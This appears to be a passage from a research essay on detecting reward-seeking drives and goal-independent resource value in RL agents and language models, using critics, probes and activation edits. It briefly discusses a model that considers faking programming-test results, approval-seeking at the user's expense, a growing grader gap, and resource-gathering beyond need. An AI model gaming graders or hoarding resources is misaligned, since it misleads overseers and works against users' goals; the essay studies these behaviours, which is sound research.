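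Seeking reward is also different from cheating to get it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that considers faking the results of a programming test but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. The model is reward-seeking even though it behaves as its designers intended. By contrast, an agent playing a well-known boat-racing game earned points by going in circles, but it had no concept of a grader. As with the robot on a frame day, good behavior on a familiar task can come from a model that seeks reward or from one that doesn't.

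Under the definition used here, a model that answers 4 when the user wants an odd number has a drive towards approval, because it pursues approval at the expense of the user's goal. Højmark and colleagues don't try to determine whether a reward-seeking model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping training from changing it. A critic that correctly predicted the grader's score would show an excess only if the inspector measured the return by what the user asked for.

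### Why variety could favor a shared strategy

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The variety of training environments may be one influence. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

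A strategy that carries over between environments can get more practice than a skill specific to one, much as a shared weight gets more updates than the corrections to it. A model that makes 1,000 attempts in one environment has 1,000 chances to learn the skills specific to that environment. If those attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, it has only 10 chances in each, but it can still practice a strategy that works in all of them 1,000 times. Working out what the grader rewards could be such a strategy.

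*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a toy model where an agent can earn reward either by reasoning about reward or through skills that don't require such reasoning. The less often the agent reasons about reward at the start, the more varied its training has to be before this reasoning takes over. On a log-log plot, the required variety against the starting frequency is almost a straight line. The result depends on assuming that reasoning about reward helps and transfers well between environments. Arithmetic transfers well too, so a strategy that becomes common in varied training need not be a drive or even undesirable.

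Training reinforces successful reward-seeking in every environment, but it reinforces gathering resources only where they help, and trainers can include goals for which they don't. A greater variety of goals could therefore strengthen or weaken a shared preference for resources. In the regression with a penalty of 1, if the resource is worth 1 under 99 goals and 0 under one, its estimated worth under that one goal is 0.495. If it is worth 1 under 50 goals and 0 under the other 50, the estimate where it is useless falls to 0.25. The growing grader gap in o3 shows that a shared aim can strengthen during training, but Højmark and colleagues measured a preference for the grader's approval, which is weak evidence about whether a model would also learn to gather resources it doesn't need.

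## Reading shared value from a trained network

An inspector could measure the shared value of the workshop robot's wrench in six steps:

1. Choose a set of states and a list of goals, and decide how much weight each goal gets. Hold each state fixed and run the critic on it once for every goal.
2. Average the outputs over the goals.
3. Change only the resource, so that the wrench is in the robot's hand instead of on the wall, and repeat. The difference between the two averages is the critic's shared value for holding the wrench.
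4. Start the robot from both states many times under each goal, and compare its returns with the critic's estimates.
5. Train a *probe*, a small model that reads a chosen quantity from the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). Train it to read the shared value while the network works on some goals, and test it on others.
6. Alter the activations that the probe relies on, and see whether the robot's choices change under goals for which the wrench is useless.

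### Estimates and returns

The first four steps need only the critic's outputs and the robot's behavior. The next table gives invented results for a robot that gains nothing from the wrench when it paints. Each entry is the change in value from holding the wrench.

| | Frame | Tap | Pump | Board | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimate | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Measured return | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
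| Excess | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The large shared value of 0.31 is almost entirely correct. The 0.06 under the painting card is suspicious. It is larger than the 0.02 lost by making a useless trip to the wall in the earlier example, so an agent that acted on these estimates might make the trip. If the critic's training loss leaves an offset undetermined, the inspector has to remove it before making this comparison.

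Measuring returns this precisely takes many attempts. If returns vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.1, then 200 attempts from each of the two states give the measured difference a standard error of 0.01. Halving that error takes 800 attempts from each state, and the inspector needs another 800 from each state for every other goal. Using the same random events for both states can reduce the number of attempts needed.

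Changing only the resource is also hard. An inspector who puts the wrench in the robot's hand has to remove it from the wall, because a critic's estimate for an impossible scene indicates little about what the critic has learned.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Averaged outputs don't show how the network computes its estimates. One network might compute a default value for holding a wrench and then correct it for the current card, while another might compute the wrench's value separately for each card. Both could produce the estimates in the table, but on a new card for varnishing, the first network might use its default value, as the regression with a shared weight did.

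To look for such a default, the inspector collects activations while the network works on the frame and the tap, and fits a probe, which is a weighted sum of those activations, to each state's average value. The inspector then switches to the pump and the board, uses new states, and checks whether the probe's outputs still match the averages. The activations must come from after the goal has entered the network, because earlier activations are identical for every card and the probe would pass the test automatically.

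The painting card is especially useful here because it helps separate the shared value from the critic's own output, which is easy to mistake for it. On a frame day, the wrench adds 0.38 to the current estimate and 0.31 to the average, so a probe could get close to one by reading the other. On a painting day, the wrench adds only 0.06 to the current estimate but still adds 0.31 to the average, so the two are easy to tell apart.

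A probe might pass this test even if the network doesn't represent the shared value. That value depends only on the state, so a probe can calculate it from any activations that describe the state in enough detail. If holding a wrench is worth 0.31 on average, a probe that only detects a wrench in the robot's hand will do well. To check for this, the inspector could include states where the robot holds a broken wrench, which looks much the same but doesn't help with any goal.

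Control probes test for the same problem more generally. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, call a representation *learned* only if an equally simple function can't read the same thing straight from the network's input. They also suggest replacing the network's layers with a random function and retraining the probe. If the probe does as well, the trained network has contributed nothing that the probe needed. An inspector can also check whether the probe can learn arbitrary numbers assigned to the states, since a probe that can is powerful enough to find almost anything.

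A probe that passes all the controls would show that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues describe a network whose activations fall into two parts, and later layers use only the second. A probe could decode something perfectly from the first part even though that part has no effect on the output.

### Changing the activations

A 2017 experiment shows how to test whether a network uses the information in one of its neurons. The experimenters trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons tracked whether a review was favorable. As Li and colleagues recount, the experimenters then fixed that neuron's activation while the network wrote text. The network wrote negative reviews when the activation was fixed at 0 and positive ones when it was fixed at 1.

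The same can be done with a probe that combines many neurons. Suppose its reading is u·h + b, where h is the list of activations and u holds the probe's weights. The smallest edit that changes the reading by Δ is to add

Δu/(u·u)

to h. If u is (3,4), lowering the reading by 0.5 means subtracting (0.06,0.08). This edit has a length of 0.1, so the natural control is another edit of length 0.1 in a random direction.

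Lowering the reading is more informative than raising it. Suppose the robot fetches the wrench on 30% of painting days, with no gain in measured return. If lowering the reading cuts this to 5%, while random edits leave it near 30% and the robot still paints as well as before, the shared value probably helped to cause the useless trips. But if the robot never made such trips until the inspector raised the reading, the edit would have created the habit.

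The goal also matters, because on a frame day, lowering the reading might stop the robot from fetching a wrench it needs, which would be just as likely if the shared value were a genuine forecast. In an actor-critic agent, the inspector has to find and edit the shared value in the actor, since a direction found in the critic may have no counterpart there.

### Robots that follow written instructions

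No published study appears to have carried out this procedure, or even measured the goal-independent part of value in an agent trained on many goals. The closest work is on robot policies that receive a camera image and a written instruction.

In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) studied several such policies, which learn by imitating demonstrations and never receive a reward. They collected 1,400 successful and failed attempts at simulated tasks such as pushing a plate or opening a drawer. They gave each moment a target of 0 if the attempt failed, or 0.99ⁿ if it succeeded n steps later. A linear probe on a policy called Pi0.5 explained 74% of the variance in these targets on new attempts at familiar tasks, and 55% on tasks left out of the probe's training.

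The controls make the second figure less impressive. A random projection explained 39% of the variance on the left-out tasks, and DINOv2, a general image network not trained to control robots, explained 51%. Most of what the probe read was therefore available without robotics training.

The probe worked best on activations from the part of Pi0.5 that processes the image, which doesn't receive the instruction. Its reading for a given image is therefore the same under every goal, but it doesn't necessarily measure the goal-independent component of value, because each image came from an attempt at one particular task. An image of a bottle halfway to the wine rack shows both what the robot was trying to do and how well it was going, so the probe could learn how attempts usually turn out from similar scenes. To get the goal-independent component, the researchers would also have to find out how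 good the same scene is for other goals, such as opening a drawer.

Zhang and colleagues took the first step of the procedure, using activations from a later part of Pi0.5 that receives the instruction. They held the image fixed and swapped the instruction in 14,080 pairs. The robot was usually partway through the original task, so the original instruction should have produced the higher reading. It did so in only 53.7% of the pairs, with an average difference of +0.12. With a second random seed, the average difference was −0.08. Results also varied widely between tasks. The original instruction produced readings 1.24 higher for the wine rack but 1.40 lower for the top drawer.

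These shifts are larger than the targets' full range of 0 to 1. The probe is evidently unreliable when the image and the instruction don't match, a combination absent from its training data. Averaging such readings over many instructions would therefore give a poor estimate of shared value. The researchers also say that the probe is not a calibrated reward model. They didn't add or remove any resource.

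In a better-controlled comparison, they paired moments from the same task and the same time step. The probe gave the higher reading to the moment with the higher target 94% of the time, so its readings reflected more than the task or the time step. They compare this with 50% when the labels were swapped at random, but any probe would score about 50% on that test.

The researchers then used the probe to choose among 16 short action sequences that Pi0.5 proposed. The success rate for pushing the plate was 44.3%, compared with 33.7% for a random choice among the 16 and 26.7% for the policy's usual behavior. This is encouraging for improving robots, but it doesn't show that Pi0.5 relies on what the probe reads when it acts alone, because the researchers chose the sequences. Their rule also used a simulator, favoring any sequence that completed the task in simulation and otherwise adding the simulator's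 reward to the probe's score.

Whether a probe works on new goals seems to depend on the tasks and on what the probe predicts. On another set of tasks, RobotWin, probes that explained more than 80% of the variance on familiar tasks did worse than a constant guess on new ones. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, had more success with a simpler quantity, the fraction of an attempt still to go. They trained a linear probe on successful demonstrations and raised an alarm when a robot fell behind schedule. They tested this on six simulated tasks, trying all 20 ways of training on three and testing on the other three. The alarm score was higher for a failed attempt than for a successful one in about 90% of comparisons, almost the same rate as when the probe was trained on all six tasks.

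This policy probably represents progress on different tasks in similar ways. But the alarm also depends on elapsed time, because it compares the probe's reading with the time a successful attempt normally takes. Bhardwaj and colleagues read activations but didn't alter them.

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, took that further step with a language model that carries out household and science tasks in text-based simulators. They judged each step of an attempt by sampling many continuations from it and recording how well these turned out. Linear probes could separate successful steps from failing ones, and pushing the activations towards the "success" direction improved the model's performance in preliminary tests. This is some evidence that the direction affects behavior, but better performance on the current task is not evidence of a drive.

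### Editing an agent's inventory

The clearest example of changing one thing in a state comes from an agent with a single reward function. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, October 2026) examines the critic of an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and tries to mine a diamond. Each of 22 achievements earns a reward of 1, but only the first time in an episode. Gaining a point of health adds 0.1, and losing one subtracts 0.1.

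The agent learned with proximal policy optimization, an actor-critic method. The researchers took its networks after 10 billion training steps and recorded 10,000 new episodes, about 9.4 million steps in all. They then edited states from these episodes and checked whether the critic's estimates followed the order that the game's rules imply.

The researchers first edited the agent's inventory. From each episode, they took one moment a fifth of the way through and another four-fifths of the way through. They swapped the two inventories and left everything else unchanged, including the agent's health and the terrain. In 89.1% of the episode pairs, the late-game inventory lowered the critic's estimate in both scenes. Random estimates would have produced this result about a quarter of the time.

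That result is surprising, given how useful tools are in the game. Naderi and colleagues attribute it to each achievement being rewarded only once. The agent has no memory, so a full inventory is its best evidence that it has already collected most of the rewards.

Suppose the agent needs 10 steps to make a stone pickaxe and then 10 more to reach some iron, with γ = 0.99 as in the study. At the start, the two rewards are worth 0.90 + 0.82 = 1.72. Once the agent has made the pickaxe, only the iron reward remains, and it is worth 0.90 because it is 10 steps away. The value is therefore 0.82 lower when the agent has the pickaxe, even though it can't collect iron without one.

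The negative sign doesn't show an aversion to tools, and the agent could even have a drive to get them. If the critic in this example added an undeserved 0.3 for holding the pickaxe, the value would still drop by 0.52. Only a comparison with returns would reveal the extra 0.3, and the inspector would have to make the edit carefully. If the inspector adds a pickaxe to the inventory but leaves the game's record of achievements unchanged, the game will still reward the agent for the first pickaxe it makes. The edit itself would then raise the true return above the value the critic has learned for an agent with a pickaxe.

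In the second test, the researchers checked whether the critic had learned what a tool is for. A player can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 states from just before the agent got its first diamond of an episode and made four versions of each, with the diamond, the pickaxe, both or neither. The critic gave the version with both the highest estimate in 95.61% of the states. In the same test with iron and a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67%. For the diamond test, they left out states in which the agent had the materials to make a new pickaxe, because it could then have earned a reward for the pickaxe as well as the diamond.

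This interaction is between two parts of the state, not between the state and the goal. It also covers only diamonds the agent was about to collect. The researchers replaced each missing diamond with stone, which the agent can mine, so the comparison wasn't completely neutral.

The third test concerned water, which the agent needs to stay healthy. The researchers took 9,473 states in which water was in view and the agent was five steps away from a drink. They set its health to 2 or 9 (the maximum) and its water level to 0 or 9. For each of the four combinations, they measured how much the critic's estimate fell when they replaced the visible water with grass. In 82.25% of the states, the water added value when the agent was both weak and thirsty, and added more than in any of the other three conditions. Thirst had a more consistent effect than low health. When the agent was weak, water was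 worth more at a water level of 0 than at 9 in 98.47% of the states.

Need can act here much as the goal does in the workshop. A means should be worth more when the agent needs it, and the critic's values followed that pattern. But these comparisons can't rule out a drive, because a fixed bonus for seeing water would raise all four differences equally and leave their order unchanged. To detect the bonus, the researchers would have to compare the size of each difference with the reward that follows. They didn't measure returns from the edited states, and instead compared the critic with the game's rules.

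The same agent walked into lava in 69.0% of the recorded episodes, which ended the episode without a penalty. In 71.84% of these cases, the critic's estimate was negative just beforehand, and the agent was nearly always short of food, water or energy. Naderi and colleagues conclude that it was avoiding the penalties for losing health. If so, the agent treated survival as a means to reward and gave it up when there was little reward left to gain.

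Some of the deaths may have been mistakes, since 64.2% of the episodes without a diamond also ended in lava. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and did better at the two hardest achievements. This doesn't show whether the earlier deaths were mistakes, because the penalty would also teach an agent to be more careful near lava.

The study shows how to edit a state and why the sign of a resource's value can mislead. It doesn't measure a goal-independent component, because it uses only one reward function and so can't average over goals. The results also come from a single training seed.

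### Value neurons in language models

A language model works on many tasks, so it is a closer match to a goal-conditioned agent. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. They use "neuron" to mean one entry in the list of numbers that a layer passes on to the next. They trained a small two-layer probe on all the neurons in a layer, using temporal difference learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Then they removed the neurons with the smallest weights in the probe and checked how well the rest could predict success before the model started writing its answer.

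Under 1% of the neurons predicted success about as well as the full set. The researchers call these *value neurons* and found them in models from several families, on mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following questions.

To test whether the model depends on these neurons, they set the activations of the top 1% in a single layer to zero. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 trained further with reinforcement learning, normally solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition mathematics questions. Its accuracy fell to an average of 20.3% across four separate experiments, one for each of layers 2 to 5, and to 1.2% in the layer 5 experiment. Removing the same number of random neurons left the average at 74.6%, and removing neurons that help to predict the next word left it at 76.4%. The most damaging of the main controls, a method that picks neurons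 by the size of their weights and activations, reduced it to 65.8%.

The neurons that probes selected on different datasets also overlapped more than chance would predict, and the overlap grew as the researchers narrowed the selection. They also compared the original Qwen 2.5 with a version trained with reinforcement learning. When they selected 1% of the neurons in each model, roughly 44% of each selection was the same, compared with about 1% expected by chance. So this signal seems to exist before reinforcement learning.

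The large loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because a neuron can be essential without carrying an estimate of value, just as a robot stops working if someone cuts its power cable. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a few "keystone neurons" whose removal makes a language model collapse, while removing the same number of random neurons from the same kinds of component does limited damage.

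Xu and colleagues tested factual recall to try to rule out a general collapse in performance. Setting the value neurons in layer 2 to zero lowered accuracy by 38 points on MATH500 and 40 points on another set of mathematics problems, but changed it by less than 4 points on two sets of factual questions. That counts against a general collapse for layer 2. They didn't report the same test for layer 5, where the damage to mathematical performance was almost total. Long chains of reasoning may also be more fragile than one-step recall, whatever the neurons represent.

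The researchers call the interventions preliminary and not "conclusive causal evidence". They warn that a probe trained on a different sample of the model's answers might select different neurons, and that some of the selected neurons may just have unusually large activations. They credit an independent, preregistered replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results. They haven't tested models with more than 32 billion parameters or open-ended tasks without a clear reward.

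Even if the neurons do carry an estimate of success on every task, this would still be different from a value that all tasks share. In the next table, one neuron correctly gives the robot's chance of finishing its job in all four cases.

| | Frame | Board | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With wrench | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Without wrench | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The robot uses the same neuron to represent the wrench's value for both jobs, and removing that neuron might ruin its performance on both. Yet the goal-independent component of the wrench's value is zero, because the wrench helps with one job exactly as much as it hinders the other.

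The language-model experiment can't separate these possibilities because every question changes both the goal and the starting state. Before the model begins its answer, the value neurons may mostly reflect how hard the question is, which the additive split counts as part of the goal's average effect. Averaged over four models and two datasets, the neurons scored a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong in 67% of comparisons, and question length alone did almost as well, at 62%. After the model had finished its answer, the neurons did much better, mostly above 80%.

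A model can also estimate its chance of success without wanting the estimate to be high. It can compute that it will probably fail at a hard problem and attempt it anyway. If it wanted high readings for their own sake, it might swap the problem for an easier one when it had the chance, and nobody has shown that these neurons cause that. The researchers did improve the model's answers with a related set of neurons, which track whether each step of reasoning makes success more or less likely. But here too the researchers made the choice, by having the model write four continuations at each step and keeping the one with the best score.

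*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports a more general signal that reflects how well or badly a model is doing relative to its goals. The researchers trained language models in a maze designed to carry no emotional associations and extracted the activation pattern associated with punishment. Adding this pattern during unrelated tasks made the models describe themselves negatively. The signal appears to affect behavior across tasks and to exist before the maze training. But it still depends on the goal, so it could rise when a wrench helps and fall when the wrench gets in the way.

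An experiment on resources could use the same tools. Researchers would choose a task that needs one hour of computing time and confirm that nine extra hours don't improve the model's results. They would then compare the signal when the model has one hour available and when it has ten. A higher signal with ten hours would be an excess. If the model also gave up some of its score to get the extra hours, and stopped doing so when the researchers lowered the signal, that would be good evidence of a drive.
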